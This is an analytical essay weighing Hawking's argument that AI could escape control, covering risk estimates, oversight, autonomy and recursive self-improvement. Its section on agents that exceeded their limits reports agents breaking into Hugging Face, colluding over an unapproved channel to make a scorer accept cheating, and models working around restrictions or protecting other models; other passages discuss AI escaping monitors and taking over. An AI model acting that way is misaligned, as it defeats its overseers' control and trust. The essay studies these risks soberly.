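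Winfield was right that all these ifs make the outcome less likely than any one of them. But five ifs with a 50% chance each give a risk of about 3%, five at 80% give 33%, and five at 90% give 59%, so we can't tell from the number of ifs whether the danger is improbable. We also have to estimate the chance of the last if assuming the others have come true. For example, people would probably find it easy to switch off an ordinary program that was using too much electricity, but a superintelligent AI might anticipate the attempt.

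A month later, in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), Winfield compared the worry to imagining that someone will invent faster-than-light travel within a century and then worrying about how people might misuse it. Those fears could make us want to stop the research at once, although we have little reason to expect the invention. This is a good objection to starting from an improbable first step, but the comparison is weak because physics gives strong reasons to think that faster-than-light travel is impossible, whereas human brains show that human-level intelligence is possible.

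The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the same arithmetic to argue that the danger is serious. Carlsmith estimated the probability of six premises about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
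| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of this AI does seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| It permanently takes power from nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

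Carlsmith's estimate was therefore about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His estimate isn't directly comparable with the risk Hawking warned of, because people could lose their power permanently without dying out. Carlsmith doesn't assume in any of his six premises that AI redesigns itself, so an objection to Hawking's second step doesn't refute his argument.

Carlsmith treated the figures as rough guesses. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, so feelings may affect even a step-by-step estimate. He was also wary of being influenced by the people with whom he discussed the risk, most of whom were already concerned about it. Someone who doubts one of the numbers can still replace it and recalculate the total. For example, lowering the third premise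 from 40% to 10% cuts the total to about 1.3%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that splitting an event into stages can make it look much less likely than it is, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 2% chance, roughly the product of six 50% chances, but Trump won the nomination.

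Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably failed to update at each stage. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he suggests that Silver imagined Trump as he seemed in 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. But getting that far would have shown that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, which would have made the later stages more likely.

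People may also be reluctant to give high probabilities. Suppose a commuter lists ten steps in getting to work, such as waking up, finding the keys and catching the bus, but won't put any of them above 90%. The commuter will calculate at most a 35% chance of arriving, despite getting to work nearly every day. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article, points out that high numbers are sometimes correct. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention.

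A list of stages can also leave out other ways the event could happen. Hawking's chain, for example, leaves out the possibility that human engineers improve the AI.

These are serious problems, but they come from the numbers people put into the product rule, not from the rule itself. Silver's failure is also weak evidence against his method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Carlsmith answers that some outcomes do require many conditions, and that a forecaster who estimates the outcome directly can overlook them. The best precaution is to estimate the same risk in more than one way. Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is limited because he already knew the earlier answer and admitted that he had become used to thinking in six steps.

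*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite mistake. Someone who lists many separate routes to a disaster and slightly overestimates each will greatly overestimate the total. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total risk of just under 10%. If the forecaster puts each at 5%, which may also feel cautious, the total becomes 40%. People who warn about AI should therefore be as careful about adding routes as sceptics are about adding steps.

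### Slippery slopes

Hawking's chain resembles a slippery slope argument, which textbooks often list as a fallacy. Douglas Walton, a leading theorist of everyday argument, held that some slippery slope arguments are reasonable. In his account, a slippery slope argument concludes that someone should not take a first step because it would lead to others. At some point, which may be hard to identify in advance, they would lose control of what happens next and could no longer avoid a disaster.

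Walton considers such an argument reasonable if its author supports each step and offers the conclusion as a presumption that further evidence could overturn. The other side then has something to answer. In his view, the argument becomes fallacious when the author skips steps that need support, or presents the disaster as inevitable to end the discussion.

By this standard, Hawking's BBC answer is a reasonable way to open a debate, because he said only "could", but it is an incomplete argument, because he did not explain the last step. Loss of control matters most in Walton's account. If people can stop at any point, taking the first step does not commit them to the last. Rollo Carpenter disagreed with Hawking about loss of control.

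A slippery slope argument is also about what to do, so its conclusion can be reasonable even if the disaster is unlikely. A family may sensibly refuse to build a house on a slope that has a 5% chance of collapsing. Even if Winfield is right that an AI catastrophe is improbable, preventing one might still be worth a great deal of effort.

### What survival would require

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end, by asking how humanity might survive. They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. At least one premise has to be false for humanity to survive, and they describe four main ways this could happen:

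| Survival story | What happens | Premise it breaks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | AI becomes extremely powerful | AI has improved quickly, and developers have plenty of talent and money |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | AI becomes extremely powerful | The whole world has to agree, though each country or company would gain from continuing |
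| Alignment | AI's goals keep it from destroying us | Powerful AI destroys humanity | AI may compete with people for resources and resist their attempts to control it |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Powerful AI destroys humanity | The more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable the safeguards have to be |

In Hawking's chain, a plateau would stop AI before it could supersede humans. Alignment would break the last link, since people could live alongside a more capable AI. Oversight would keep AI under human control, so it could outperform people without taking away their power.

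Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a disaster has to get through all four slices. The risk is therefore the probability that a technical plateau fails, multiplied by the probability that a ban then fails, and so on through alignment and oversight. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. The risk rises to about 66% if each chance is 10%, and falls to one in 10,000 if each is 90%.

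We can also work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. To keep the total below 5%, each of the four would need about a 53% chance of working. Keeping it below 1% would require 68% each, and keeping it below 0.1% would require 82%. The chances don't have to be equal, so someone who is 99% sure of a technical plateau can keep the risk below 1% without relying on the other three. Someone who sees an 80% chance of at least one of the two plateaus needs at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works to keep the risk below 5%.

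Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk. This is persuasive if "significant" means 5%, since their moderate estimates already exceed it. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks each safeguard has a 70% chance of working. That view is not obviously extreme, and it gives a risk of 0.8%. Their definition of "destroy" also includes a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and they consider the next few thousand years, so a ban that lasted a century would not be enough.

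They also think that starting from survival puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will be safe instead of only criticising predictions of doom. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to their paper, describes this approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for what could save it. Sceptics do owe such an explanation if they call the risk negligible. But asking about survival first cannot change the probabilities, which must add up to 100% either way.

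This method can also produce a multiple-stage fallacy, because humanity is destroyed only if four separate safeguards fail. Adding two more safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing, would cut the estimate from 6.25% to 1.6%, even if both depended on the same engineers and governments as the first four. The safeguards can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city, so nobody sees a reason to ban the next, more powerful AI, which then defeats the system. Oversight matters most when the other three safeguards have already failed, so its chance of success has to be estimated for extremely powerful AI whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity, which is much harder to supervise than today's AI.

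## Will AI become autonomous?

Hawking's first step is that AI would "take off on its own", and each later step depends on an earlier one. Hoorn and Tuinhof give three reasons AI might not take off on its own: it will not be completely autonomous because humans aren't either, humans may prevent it, and other AI may prevent it. How strong these objections are depends on what "autonomous" means.

### What the chain needs

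Calling an AI autonomous might mean that it works without human input, chooses its own goals, or is beyond human control. An AI can be autonomous in one of these senses but not another. A robot vacuum cleaner works without human input, but its owner can switch it off. An AI on a computer with no network connection might choose its own goals and still be under control. A computer worm, a simple program that copies itself from machine to machine, can get beyond its author's control without choosing anything.

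Hawking's next step, in which AI redesigns itself, requires an AI that can do long and difficult work without human input. As in the argument from misaligned goals, the AI must also escape human control, but it doesn't have to choose its own goals.

The chain therefore doesn't require complete autonomy. Humans depend on crops, water and one another, but they have driven many other species to extinction. A dictator depends on soldiers and cooks, but the citizens may be unable to remove him. Hoorn and Tuinhof's comparison with humans would help their case only if an AI's dependence on people gave those people a way to stop it.

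### How much AI can do without human input

The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would make it ten times longer in a year.

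To calculate a horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the models attempt the same tasks. The usual analysis assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's horizon, then:

> P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

The number *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *b* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and 20% of those that take 108 hours.

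The 27 hours measure a task's difficulty, not how long a model can run unattended. A model may finish such a task much faster than a person would. But it fails at such tasks half the time, so few employers would leave it to work unchecked.

The straight-line assumption is only roughly right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The speed of progress is more certain than the level it has reached. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in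 every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62.

Models are also weaker at work that can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI running a laboratory or a company would have to make many such judgements.

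Time horizons are good evidence that AI can do more and more software work without human input, but not evidence about control, since a tester can stop a model halfway through a 27-hour task.

### Whether a machine could choose its own goals

Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it finds its own way to a destination, although somebody else chose the destination. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a machine could be autonomous in this stronger sense.

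Totschnig is arguing against the predominant view among people who write about the long-term risks of AI, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. They hold that a rational agent judges every possible action by how well it serves the agent's final goal. Giving up that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent will never choose to give it up. Totschnig calls this the finality argument. It leads to the fear that an AI whose final goal was to make paper clips might go on until it had turned the whole universe into them, and to the hope that an AI whose final goal was to serve humanity might do so forever.

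One reply is that people do change their goals. Someone may give up a political cause after many years and devote their life to their family. Defenders of the finality argument answer that such people never had a single final goal, because evolution left humans with competing drives, but that engineers could build a machine that has one. Totschnig accepts that this answer has some force.

His main objection is that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world. In an example he takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, the paper-clip AI has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. If the AI decides that the bent pieces of wire it is still making aren't really paper clips, it will stop. Defining the goal in technical terms wouldn't remove the problem, because scientific theories change too. A modern chemist told to collect phlogiston, a substance that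 early chemists believed escaped from burning things, would have to decide what the instruction now meant.

Defenders can reply that the AI still has the same goal and has only learned more about it. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how a superhuman AI would interpret its instructions, so in practice it would decide for itself what its goal was. This is a strong reason not to trust a carefully worded goal, but it shows only that the goal might drift.

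Totschnig also argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and would adopt only goals that it considered valid. This argument is weaker, because an AI could understand that people regard endless paper clips as pointless and still make them, just as a smoker can understand the case against smoking and still smoke. And if the AI did reject a goal because it conflicted with a deeper value, a defender of the finality argument could say that the deeper value had been its final goal.

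Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paper-clip AI and the hope of a superhuman AI under human control are both unfounded. The conclusion about the paper-clip AI goes too far, because an AI might reconsider a harmful goal and still keep it. Neither view offers much reassurance about control, since a superhuman AI would keep a bad goal if the finality argument is right and might abandon a good one if Totschnig is right.

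### Agents that exceeded their limits

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate environments communicated through a channel it had not approved. Some worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept cheating. According to the copy of the report that beSpacific (2026) published, the investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company redacted parts of the report.

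In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described how Claude, the company's AI, had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and had worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal effects. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a more serious problem when it tested the model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

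These incidents show agents working without human input, since nobody directed them step by step. They also show a partial and temporary loss of control, because the agents exceeded limits that people had set. They are much weaker evidence that AI chooses its own goals. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four other cases, reports that the company's models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given".

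Some critics therefore attribute these incidents to badly specified tasks and careless engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. She thinks it suits OpenAI to credit its models with "autonomy or intent" because this shifts responsibility away from the company. According to the Brussels university VUB, its professor Ann Dooms likewise criticised a podcaster who had described the agents as a series of "AI civilisations" capable of self-sacrifice. In Anthropic's four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause was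 "not a model deciding to break out".

This explains much of the behavior, but not all of it. Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and ran the model again. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The critics' explanation is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a capable system taking a badly specified task too far is the danger in the story of King Midas. If the critics are right, the incidents are poor evidence of machines rebelling, but they are still evidence of the kind of autonomy that Hawking's chain depends on.

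### Whether people would prevent it

Khlaaf's claim that good engineering would have been enough supports Hoorn and Tuinhof's second objection, that humans may prevent AI from becoming autonomous. Pinker makes the same objection when he advises "don't build one" about a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a longer version, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the disaster. One source for this argument is an essay by the AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues, who add that a superintelligence would have a reason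 to preserve humanity while it depended on people for energy and computer chips. This is the best argument that an AI's dependence would protect us. Another source is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn it off.

The conclusion is only that people *can* prevent the disaster. A driver can stop at every red light on the way home, but may still run one if they don't see it or are racing somebody.

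Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are unlikely to work, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. These abilities follow fairly easily from the assumption that it is far better than humans at almost everything. The argument is less convincing for an AI that is only slightly better than people at some things, because people might still be able to switch it off.

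They have more hope that people will decide not to build a superintelligence. But people would have to recognise the danger beforehand and agree not to proceed. New abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly in AI models, and the tools for studying a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Competing companies also have a motive to play down the risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI, and no leading laboratory joined. This is only moderate evidence about the future, because a company that refused to pause over a theoretical danger might still pause after a disaster.

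The incidents of 2026 show that people can be slow to notice a problem. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. One of the four cases Anthropic assessed dated from January, but the company did not find it until August. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that 2025 exercises simulating a loss of control at an AI laboratory had already shown monitoring lagging well behind what AI could do.

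People did respond, however. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and the UK institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. People usually make technology safer in this way, by learning from failures that do limited damage. Swoboda and colleagues worry that humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligence.

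In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. They expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, according to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply. On this view, people decide, when they deploy an AI, how much it does without human input. A hospital, for example, can let an AI draft prescriptions and still require a doctor to sign each one.

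Narayanan and Kapoor defend the framework in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and are expanding it into a book. In February, the Berkman Klein Center (2026) announced a paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Two agents might each complete 90% of their tasks, but one might fail only on a known type of task and the other unpredictably. A sensible organisation would give the unpredictable agent less freedom.

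This is a good description of most uses of AI today. Its weak point is competition, because a company that checks every step may lose business to one that doesn't. The incidents also show that choosing to limit an AI isn't always enough. OpenAI chose to keep its agents apart and Anthropic's testers meant to keep Claude off the internet, but both arrangements failed.

### Whether other AI would prevent it

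Hoorn and Tuinhof's remaining objection is that other AI may stop an AI from becoming autonomous. The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the intrusion.

But a defending AI must be capable enough, and the people under attack must be able to use it. Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic in its defence and had to rely on Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The US government had required the American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. Limits that make an AI harder to misuse can also make it less useful for defence.

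The objection also assumes that the other systems would side with humans. In the OpenAI case, many agents cooperated with one another. The full *Brief independent investigation* quotes one that declined to take part because it judged another agent's actions malicious, but its refusal did not prevent the break-in. Anthropic has also described test cases in which a model acted against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. If an AI monitor might protect the system it monitors, adding more monitors of the same kind will not help much.

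AI systems could make a conflict worse even while doing what their owners intended. Bishop, who doubts that computers will ever match the human mind, warns in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that badly designed autonomous weapons could rapidly escalate a conflict when they face each other.

An AI strong enough to stop every other AI would also be very hard for people to stop. People would need to be confident that it would stay under their control, which is what Hoorn and Tuinhof's objection was supposed to show.

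## Would an autonomous AI redesign itself?

Hawking said that once AI took off on its own, it would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate". Hoorn and Tuinhof reply that the step from autonomy to self-redesign is speculative. They give no argument for this, and in 2019 they hardly needed one, because AI contributed little to AI research. By late 2026, AI companies were using their models to help build the next ones, so people can now check part of Hawking's claim against evidence.

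### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good set out this idea in 1965, long before Hawking's interview, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people could, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

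The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, since a machine that beats people at everything must beat them at designing machines. The explosion doesn't follow as easily, because the improvements might shrink with each new machine. Good also began with a machine far above human level, whereas Hawking began with one that was only autonomous. An autonomous AI, such as the one in a robot vacuum cleaner, might be unable to do AI research.

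"Redesign itself" can mean several things. A program might rewrite its own code or change the billions of numbers that training has set. AI systems might do the research that produces their successors, as human engineers do now. Improvement might also keep accelerating, whoever is responsible for it. One can happen without the others. Some computer viruses, for example, have long rewritten their own code to evade detection without becoming more intelligent.

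Hawking's argument requires AI to do research that leads to much more capable AI. The AI doesn't have to edit itself, because a successor could supersede humans just as well as the original could. The speed of improvement matters mainly because it determines how long people have to react.

Bishop doubts that AI could do this research without people. He relies partly on an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose held that human mathematicians can see the truth of such statements and that a computer following the rules cannot. Bishop concludes that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. But few problems in AI research require anyone to recognise an unprovable truth. The argument also looks weaker now that OpenAI's models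 have produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to *Perplexity and Intelligence* by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026).

### Whether an AI would want a better successor

Greater intelligence would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Swoboda and colleagues therefore count cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal, alongside protecting itself, gathering resources and keeping its goals unchanged.

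In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) points out that these goals can conflict. Suppose an AI that wants to win at chess could train a far more capable successor. Training might give the successor a slightly different goal, and the original would have trouble checking whether it had. A successor that wanted something else would have reasons to take the original's resources and resist its interference. The original would then face the same control problem that people face with AI, and might sensibly decide not to build the successor.

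This argument cleverly turns the case for danger against itself. If it is hard to give a new AI the right goals, an AI has reason to hesitate before creating one. If it is easy, people can probably do it too, and AI is less dangerous to begin with.

But an AI that was better at research than people might find a method they had missed, and could then trust its successor while people still could not. It might also improve itself in small steps and test each one. An AI that expected a rival to build something more powerful might take the risk, as a company might. Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that understands the danger, cares about the distant future and has no reason to hurry.

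The AI also has to be free to refuse, because people can order it to work on its successor, and a system that does as it is told needs no motive of its own. AI companies are openly preparing for AI to do this work. Pachocki proposed that they agree on common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means that each improvement helps to produce the next.

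AI may therefore help to redesign AI whether or not it is autonomous. This weakens Hoorn and Tuinhof's objection, because the second step of the chain can happen even if autonomy does not cause it. The people who order the research can also stop ordering it, unless AI has already escaped their control, as the chain assumes it has.

### When improvement speeds up

Whether such research would keep accelerating is partly a mathematical question. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much a company can get done with a fixed set of computers. If S doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so research effort grows in proportion to S. A standard model from the economics of growth then gives:

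> (dS/dt) / S = c × S^(λ − β)

The left side is the growth rate of S, and *c* is a constant. The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, so the pace doubles if λ is 1 and rises by less if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time S doubles, the pace of progress from the same effort falls by a factor of 2^β.

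Every doubling of S thus adds researchers and also makes the remaining problems harder. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers matter more and growth accelerates. If β is greater, growth slows. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year:

| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for S to grow 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
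| 0.3 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 31 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 87 months |

With β at 0.3, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the formula fits infinitely many into 41 months. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, when the computers reach their limit or nothing is left to improve. It doesn't predict whether this would happen after three doublings or thirty.

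With β at 1.3, the growth rate of S falls, but S still rises 16-fold in just over seven years. Its monthly gains also get larger, as it goes from 1 to 2 in the first 12 months and from 2 to 4 in the next 17. Hawking's "ever increasing rate" could describe this case as well as the explosive one. Humans, whose biology evolves far more slowly, might lose the competition in either case, but they would have years longer to prepare in the slow one.

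### Harder ideas and scarce computers

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest argument that growth in AI's intelligence would not accelerate for long. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will go through a period of accelerating growth and end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders have offered too little evidence for it.

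One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers have kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but economists found that this came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but weaker evidence against an explosion. The number of transistors doubled about 20 times over the four decades studied, so each doubling raised the effort required by only about 15%. In the formula, that makes β about a fifth of λ. If research effort had doubled each time the number of transistors did, progress would have accelerated. Software may be different, and nobody has measured β or λ for AI research with much confidence.

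Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast.

He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things that produce it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. If AI research works the same way, S could double every few months while the AI's abilities rose only steadily. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent than people. It is a weaker objection to the idea that AI will overtake them, since steady gains were enough for computers to overtake people at chess.

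Computing power is probably the most important bottleneck, because researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power stays the same, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labour, which halves λ in the formula. Someone who started with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5 would expect acceleration, but with λ at 0.4 they should expect growth to slow.

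Also, some methods may work only in very large models, so researchers with a fixed number of computers might never discover them, however clever they were.

### AI research at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a team from METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, records of staffing and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

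If that is right, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Suppose computing power and better software used to contribute equally to progress. If only software speeds up, software progress has to be three times as fast to double the overall rate. In Cotra's model, that takes nine times as much labour. She allows for a range of four to nine times, but raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. Workers' impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence, and Cotra had not seen the confidential version of the assessment.

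The doubling is uncertain too. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

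Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, might instead explain why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models. Nobody credited that jump to AI doing research, and the same technique might have reached Anthropic later. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

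This is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the original jump. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later, and METR's reasons are among the parts Anthropic removed.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages, in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Based on the assessment, he now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in computing power also counts against the view of some economists that labour alone can hardly speed up research. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

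### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's evidence is about the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Pachocki reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the comparison, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing the mathematical results. He writes that research on this stage of training could conceivably see an avalanche of advances like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027.

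OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Two straight lines fit the results best, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

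We can't tell from the loss curve whether humans or AI did the research behind this striking break. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. It may then have solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it already had. That would produce a steep fall without any help from AI, and the fall would end once the company had caught up.

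The figures fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training made the models much more capable. He adds that the sample of code is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Several more years of data would help separate the explanations, because a backlog of human research should run out, while a feedback loop should not.

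### Whether AI can choose the right experiments

AI researchers need research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Better taste could ease the shortage of computing power, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments to get a result can get twice as many results from the same computers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist manipulation. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts took part, with at least two trying each problem under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score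 and the model took 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

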